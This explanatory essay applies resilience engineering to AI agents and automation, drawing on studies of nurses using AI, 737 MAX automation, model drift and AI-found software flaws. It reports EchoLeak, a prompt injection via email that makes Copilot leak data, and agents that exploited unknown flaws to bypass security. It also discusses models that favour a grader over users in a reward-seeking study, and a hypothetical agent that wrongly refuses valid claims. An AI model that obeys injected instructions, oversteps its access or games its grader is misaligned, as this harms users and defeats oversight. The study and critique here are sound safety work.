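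The three mismatches all concern the core of the theory. People on the project did not see capacity for maneuver as something to track, did not treat risk as depending on how much of it remained, and did not generally distinguish base from extended capacity. Moerman and colleagues find the first mismatch understandable, because nobody can yet measure capacity for maneuver in such a project. The mismatches are not strong evidence against Woods's theory, since an organisation can run out of capacity without having a name for it.

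But the scoring is inconsistent. Moerman and colleagues recorded a match for the claim that events exhaust capacity for maneuver, because early technical and organisational problems had exhausted it. They based that match on what happened, but they based the mismatches on what people recognised. They also recorded a match for the claim that being in control means managing the risk of saturation, although their evidence was ordinary risk management, which according to their own notes does not reflect that risk. The score of 21 out of 24 therefore gives only a rough idea of how well the theory fits.

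The result is further limited because Moerman and colleagues picked the V250 as an example of failure, while Woods wants to explain why some systems fail and others don't. Successful train projects may well have had optimistic managers and conflicting goals too. The study didn't compare the theory with any rival, and Moerman and colleagues acknowledge that a single coder may have found what the theory led them to expect. Only three or four of the 176 items relate to S1 and about as many to S8, so the evidence on both is thin.

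The study shows that Woods' concepts can organise a long and messy record and direct attention to problems between organisations, which an investigator looking for a faulty part could miss. To test whether the concepts can also predict failure, researchers could estimate how much spare capacity several train projects had before service began, without knowing which ones later failed.

### Measuring extensibility in AI agents

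*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (August 2026) proposed a measure of graceful extensibility for embodied agents, which are AI systems that act in a physical or simulated space. The researchers ran ten agent methods on 400 simulated household tasks, such as finding and moving objects. They disturbed the surroundings, the objects and the instructions, and rated the severity of each disturbance from 0 to 1.

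At each level of stress, they compare five quantities with preset thresholds: progress on the task, completion of its parts, the extra effort of recovering from disruptions, the stability of the agent's behaviour, and constraint violations. Each comparison gives a ratio, with 1 or more being acceptable. They then average the worst few ratios and subtract 1 to get a margin. The agent's "stress capacity" is the highest stress level at which this margin is at least zero. The ten methods scored between 0.21 and 0.85.

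Because the measure uses an average, one good result can hide a bad one. If the two worst ratios are 0.8 and 1.3, their average is 1.05 and the agent passes despite missing a threshold. Stress capacity also differs sharply from success rate. CycleVLA had a stress capacity of 0.72 but succeeded at only 22% of its tasks, while SMART-LLM had a stress capacity of 0.40 and succeeded at 56%.

A larger problem is that this may not be graceful extensibility. The researchers describe it as performance that declines gracefully and predictably under stress, which is closer to graceful degradation. Graceful extensibility in Woods' sense requires a system to extend what it can do. But an agent can have a high stress capacity simply because its designers expected such disturbances and built in a wide tolerance, which is robustness.

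The researchers' own improvement illustrates the difference. They noticed that some agents under high stress kept waiting without making progress, so they added a monitor that detects this and prompts the agent to do something useful or stop. Completion under stress rose from 83% to 92%, while the cost of recovery nearly tripled. The monitor helps with a problem the researchers had already seen, but it doesn't give the agent a general ability to handle new problems.

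Stresses set in advance can still surprise those being tested, though, as NASA's trainers could surprise the staff of mission control with anomalies they had already written. Testers could do the same with AI agents by choosing disturbances that the developers had not prepared for and keeping them secret until the developers had finished. They would then record whether an agent found a new way to work, for instance by asking a person for help or giving up a less important goal. Each round would need new disturbances, because developers would prepare for any that became known.

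The measurements would have to change too. The insurance company can handle 100 cases an hour once its telephone staff are helping, and so can a company that permanently employs enough reviewers for 100. A test that records only the most cases each company can handle per hour would give both the same score. To detect the extension, a tester would need to know the capacity before the surge (60 cases an hour), the capacity after it (100 cases an hour) and how long the increase took (either thirty minutes or two hours).

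## How the ideas are applied to AI at work and to deployed models

An automated system can exceed its limits without anyone noticing, because it keeps operating as if nothing had changed. Sidney Dekker and David Woods describe this danger in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024). Such automation is wrong because its actions fit its model of the world but not the actual situation. It is strong because people have given it the authority to act, and silent because it gives them little sign of what it is doing or will do next. The airline's chat assistant was all three on the morning after the eruption, when it fluently refused refunds under rules that no longer applied.

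Dekker and Woods' main case is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be rising too steeply. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor gave false readings, it pushed the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. It moved the tail surface faster than the pilots could counter with their electric switches, and it could start again five seconds after it stopped. The crew in the 2018 crash did not know that MCAS existed.

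Dekker and Woods think the automation in the Boeing 737 MAX includes the sensor, the warnings and the pilots' means of overriding the software, as well as the software itself. They therefore disagree with the many people who said after the crashes that the automation hadn't failed because the software did what its designers intended. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that a good benchmark score describes one component of an AI system and can't establish that the whole system is safe. They add that Boeing had cited the flight-control subsystem's record in a military tanker as evidence of safety, although the version in the MAX had important differences.

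Adding a second sensor would have been a routine fix, and Leveson's method of designing controls for each hazard is meant to find such gaps. Dekker and Woods accept that each case has such a fix, but they worry that engineers repair one system at a time and never treat misbehaving automation as a general risk. The 737 MAX shows how bad the result can be, but a case chosen because it ended in disaster can't show how often strong automation causes or prevents accidents.

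### Nurses with an AI early-warning tool

AI can mislead people even when it has no authority to act. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and Woods tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, in an experiment they describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and they worked with four kinds of help:

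- no AI
- a percentage giving the AI's prediction that the patient would need emergency care
- AI annotations marking the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they rated emergencies higher than other patients. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

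A loss can exceed 100%, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that nurses without AI rate their worry at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. If they do 60% better, the gap grows to 4.8 points. If they do 100% worse, it disappears. At 120% worse, they are slightly more worried about the patients who are safe than about the emergencies.

Adding the annotations to the prediction made little difference, even though they sometimes marked data that didn't support the prediction and so could have exposed a bad one. Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. Annotations without a prediction helped and harmed in the same way as predictions, but less.

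The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own, and its misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge those cases too, even though the two might have been expected to cover each other's weaknesses. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants were still assessing the patients rather than simply leaving the decision to the AI, but couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong.

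The large sample makes this stronger evidence than most of the field's case studies, though nearly all the participants were students. They also worked from a screen and could not go and look at the patient, as a nurse on a ward can. Participants could not ask the tool about the number it gave, so nurses might respond differently to a model they can ask for its reasons.

### Testing people and AI together

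Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that developers should test AI together with the people who will use it, on cases where the AI does well, cases where it struggles and cases where it fails. They call this joint activity testing, where joint activity means work in which people and machines depend on one another and must coordinate. Testers should report the results for each kind of case separately, because an average can hide the failures.

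For example, suppose an AI tool is right in nine cases out of ten and improves nurses' judgement by 60% each time. In the tenth case it misleads them, and they do 110% worse, which means they are more worried about the wrong patients. The average is still a 43% improvement, so the tool looks worth buying if it is judged only by its average.

A hospital could test its sepsis alert this way before using it. Some test patients would have correct scores, some would have borderline ones, and some would be getting worse while the list showed a reassuring score of 40. The hospital would compare how many of that last group the nurses caught with and without the alert. If they caught fewer with the alert, better average accuracy wouldn't settle whether to deploy it.

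These tests are slow and expensive, and the three researchers admit that no test can cover every situation. They therefore warn against patching each failure and declaring the tool safe. They would rather test whether people can recognise a bad prediction and recover from it, since that ability may also help with failures that nobody tested.

### When automated systems interact

Unlike the nurses, who had one AI tool, airline crews work with many automated systems that affect one another. In a 2025 report, *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*, Rayo and colleagues re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They traced how mismatches between the crew, the automation and the actual situation arose, and how they were resolved or grew worse. Woods summarises the findings in his slides on AI agents.

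One finding is that when one system compensates for another's fault, it can leave the aircraft in a state that is harder to recover from. For example, a false height reading could make the automatic throttle cut engine power as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot then raises the nose to stay on the correct path, and the aircraft slows. Because the crew see the aircraft following the right path, they may not notice the falling speed until the aircraft is almost too slow to fly.

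Safety features also caused problems. Automatic monitors delayed the crew's diagnosis when they missed a fault, and could prompt the wrong action when they gave a false alert. Hidden connections could turn apparent backups into a single point of failure. Crews sometimes couldn't tell which system was controlling what, and control could return to them late and abruptly. Crews still played a central part in resolving the problems, mostly by switching systems on or off and changing what each one was doing.

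Companies that use one AI model to check another could face similar problems. If both models read the same faulty record, the second may approve the first one's mistake, and a person who sees them agree has less reason to check. The aviation cases make this plausible but don't show how common it is. All 18 were flights on which something went wrong, so they leave out flights on which one system corrected another and nobody filed a report.

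### Watching a model after deployment

Test results from before deployment also go out of date, even if nobody changes the model. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four had passed their tests before deployment, but they got worse even though the organisation kept the models and their alarm thresholds the same.

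Kopanitsa measured discrimination and calibration, which can change separately. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a patient who develops the condition gets a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. If a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis and only 20 develop it, the calibration is poor, even if the model ranked everyone correctly. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the model's predictions are too extreme.

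The sepsis model's calibration deteriorated first:

| Period | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| First six months | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| After six months | 0.75 | 0.69 |

A hospital that checked only the ranking would have seen almost no change in the first six months. But alarms depend on the percentages, so a fixed threshold could already have been producing too many or too few alarms.

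Checking calibration requires knowing which patients became ill, which took 3 to 14 days for sepsis. Kopanitsa therefore also looked at signals available immediately, such as how many of the model's inputs were missing and how late the data arrived. These signals worsened before or alongside calibration and were more closely associated with its decline than changes in patient demographics were.

The study found associations within one organisation and did not measure harm to patients. Kopanitsa also didn't test an alarm based on missing or late data, so a hospital wouldn't know how many false warnings to expect. This kind of monitoring would also have missed the airline assistant's wrong answers after the government changed the refund rules, because every customer's message still arrived complete and on time. Only someone who knew about the new rules or looked into the complaints could have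 noticed the errors.

### Which records an investigation needs

When an AI agent causes harm, investigators need to reconstruct what it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes looking for three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in how the agent notices, interprets, decides or acts, and the term doesn't imply that it has a human-like mind.

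They illustrate this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions and make Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Public reports describe the attack but don't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's own or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two explanations could call for different fixes.

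To tell them apart, investigators would need the email, the prompts, the model's written reasoning and its outputs. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete activity logs for a set period, and longer if an investigation requires it. They also ask for records of changes to the system and of what each tool did. Public reports would include edited logs because the originals contain private information. Even complete logs have limits, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

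The proposal is a plan for investigations, and nobody has yet shown that it reduces incidents. It also concentrates on the agent, whereas resilience engineers would want to know who first noticed something odd, what that person could see, and whether they had the authority to stop the agent. They would also want logs from ordinary days. If an agent often misreads an instruction and a colleague usually corrects it, an archive of incidents would include the one time the colleague was away but omit the usual corrections.

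### Agents that try to repair their own mistakes

In his December 2025 slides, Woods makes five proposals for designing networks of people and software agents, including studying how automation helped or hindered in past incidents, testing people and agents together, and tracking capacity for maneuver. He bases the proposals on his theory and on work on other kinds of automation, not on experiments with today's agents.

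The other two are about keeping up with agents while they work. Woods wants people to be able to change what each agent is doing, and how much authority it has, as fast as conditions change. He also proposes "What's Next" diagrams, which show what each agent is about to do. In the insurance company, such a diagram might have shown the review team that the agents were about to refer 90 cases an hour instead of 45. Woods acknowledges that these diagrams exist only as custom examples and that there are no tools yet for using them at scale.

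Lorin Hochstein makes a more specific prediction in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Surfing Complexity, 2026). He is answering Boris Tane's proposal that AI agents should respond first when software breaks, and call a person only when they meet something new. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but he argues that one day the agents will meet a problem they can't solve, try to repair it anyway and make it worse. People will then join late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed since, perhaps while the agents are still changing things.

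Hochstein cites a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as evidence that agents behave unexpectedly. In that incident, agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security. A human colleague who did that to finish a task would seem unreasonable. He thinks more capable agents will be harder to predict, because their behaviour will become more complex without becoming more human.

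One incident shows that such behaviour can happen, but the rest of the argument is a forecast. It depends on whether agents can recognise early enough that a problem is beyond them. Companies could test this by giving agents simulated faults that they can't repair, then recording how long they take to call someone and how much they have changed by then. A limit on the number of attempted repairs would force an earlier handover, but agents might then hand over some faults that they would have quickly fixed on the next attempt.

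### A backlog of AI-found software flaws

AI can also overload people when it works well. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of what it finds. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck reviewed this ledger and counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. Fixed flaws make up about 4% of these two groups combined.

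VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September. This resembles the situation of the insurance company's review team, with cases arriving faster than people can deal with them. But calling this saturation is an interpretation, because the ledger doesn't measure how much work the maintainers can do.

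Part of the queue is at Anthropic, which by October had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human validation as the bottleneck, so many of the new findings may never have reached a maintainer. The new service lets open-source projects sign up for free scans. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the work of validation to maintainers. It reports that one project, curl, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, so a flaw can evidently remain unfixed because maintainers don't consider it a flaw.

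The ledger also leaves out much of the repair work, because it doesn't include flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Anthropic reported in an earlier update that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Large companies may have been able to add capacity that volunteer maintainers lacked.

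Researchers could test whether maintainers are saturated by measuring how long maintainers take to fix a confirmed flaw and whether that time is rising. They could also check whether maintainers are neglecting flaws from other sources. If those repairs had slowed too, saturation would be a much better explanation than poor reports or an outdated ledger.

### Could more capable AI remove brittleness?

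METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published results in November 2026 that seem to count against Woods. Work that was far outside a model's limits last year may be routine today. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

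In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods says that ever since he began writing about brittleness in 1987, people have promised that the next advance would overcome it. He replies that every system still has limits. METR's results don't contradict this, because a time horizon is itself a kind of limit. A model with a horizon of 27 hours still fails half the tasks of that length.

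But this defence is too easy, since no improvement short of perfection could count against it. Woods also makes the testable claim that automated systems are more brittle than their owners realise, and would fail more often if people didn't step in to extend what the systems can handle. A capable agent might do some of this itself. If the airline's assistant noticed the odd complaints, looked up the new refund rules and asked a manager to suspend its answers, it would be providing graceful extensibility. Woods' theory allows for this, because its units can be software. METR's time horizons don't measure whether agents do this, since a model can complete very long tasks and still give no warning when it is about to fail.

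Better AI can also lead people to rely on it for more. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month and it fails at 1% of them, so staff deal with 10 failures. A new model fails at only 0.1%, which would mean one failure a month at the same workload. But the company gives it 100,000 tasks, so staff now deal with 100 failures. If the company has also cut staff, those who remain are closer to saturation than before.

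### When a model works for its grader

Studying ordinary work assumes that people or machines behave much the same whether or not somebody is assessing them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues give a reason to doubt this for some AI models. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which did not include safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

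A good record could mislead anyone who treats it as evidence of good work. Suppose an insurance company trains its AI claims agents on marks from reviewers, who check only whether each file is complete and each letter is polite. The agents learn to produce complete files and polite letters. If they also refuse valid claims, reviewers who study a hundred ordinary cases will still see excellent work, because the marks never depended on whether the refusals were right.

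The experiment doesn't show that deployed models commonly behave this way, because the researchers deliberately created the conflict between grader and user, and a model with safety training might respond differently. Resilience engineers face a similar problem in human workplaces, where staff may follow the written procedure more closely while an observer is watching. They can partly get around it by spending longer on the ward and asking staff about the shortcuts they take. A model's answer is weaker evidence, because the model may give whatever answer a grader seems likely to reward.

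Observers of AI therefore need evidence outside the control of the model's grader. The insurance company could have independent experts reassess a random sample of refused claims from scratch, without seeing the agent's reasons, and compare their decisions with the agent's. It could also require a person to approve the refusal of any claim above a certain amount, which would limit the damage regardless of what the agent had learned to aim for.
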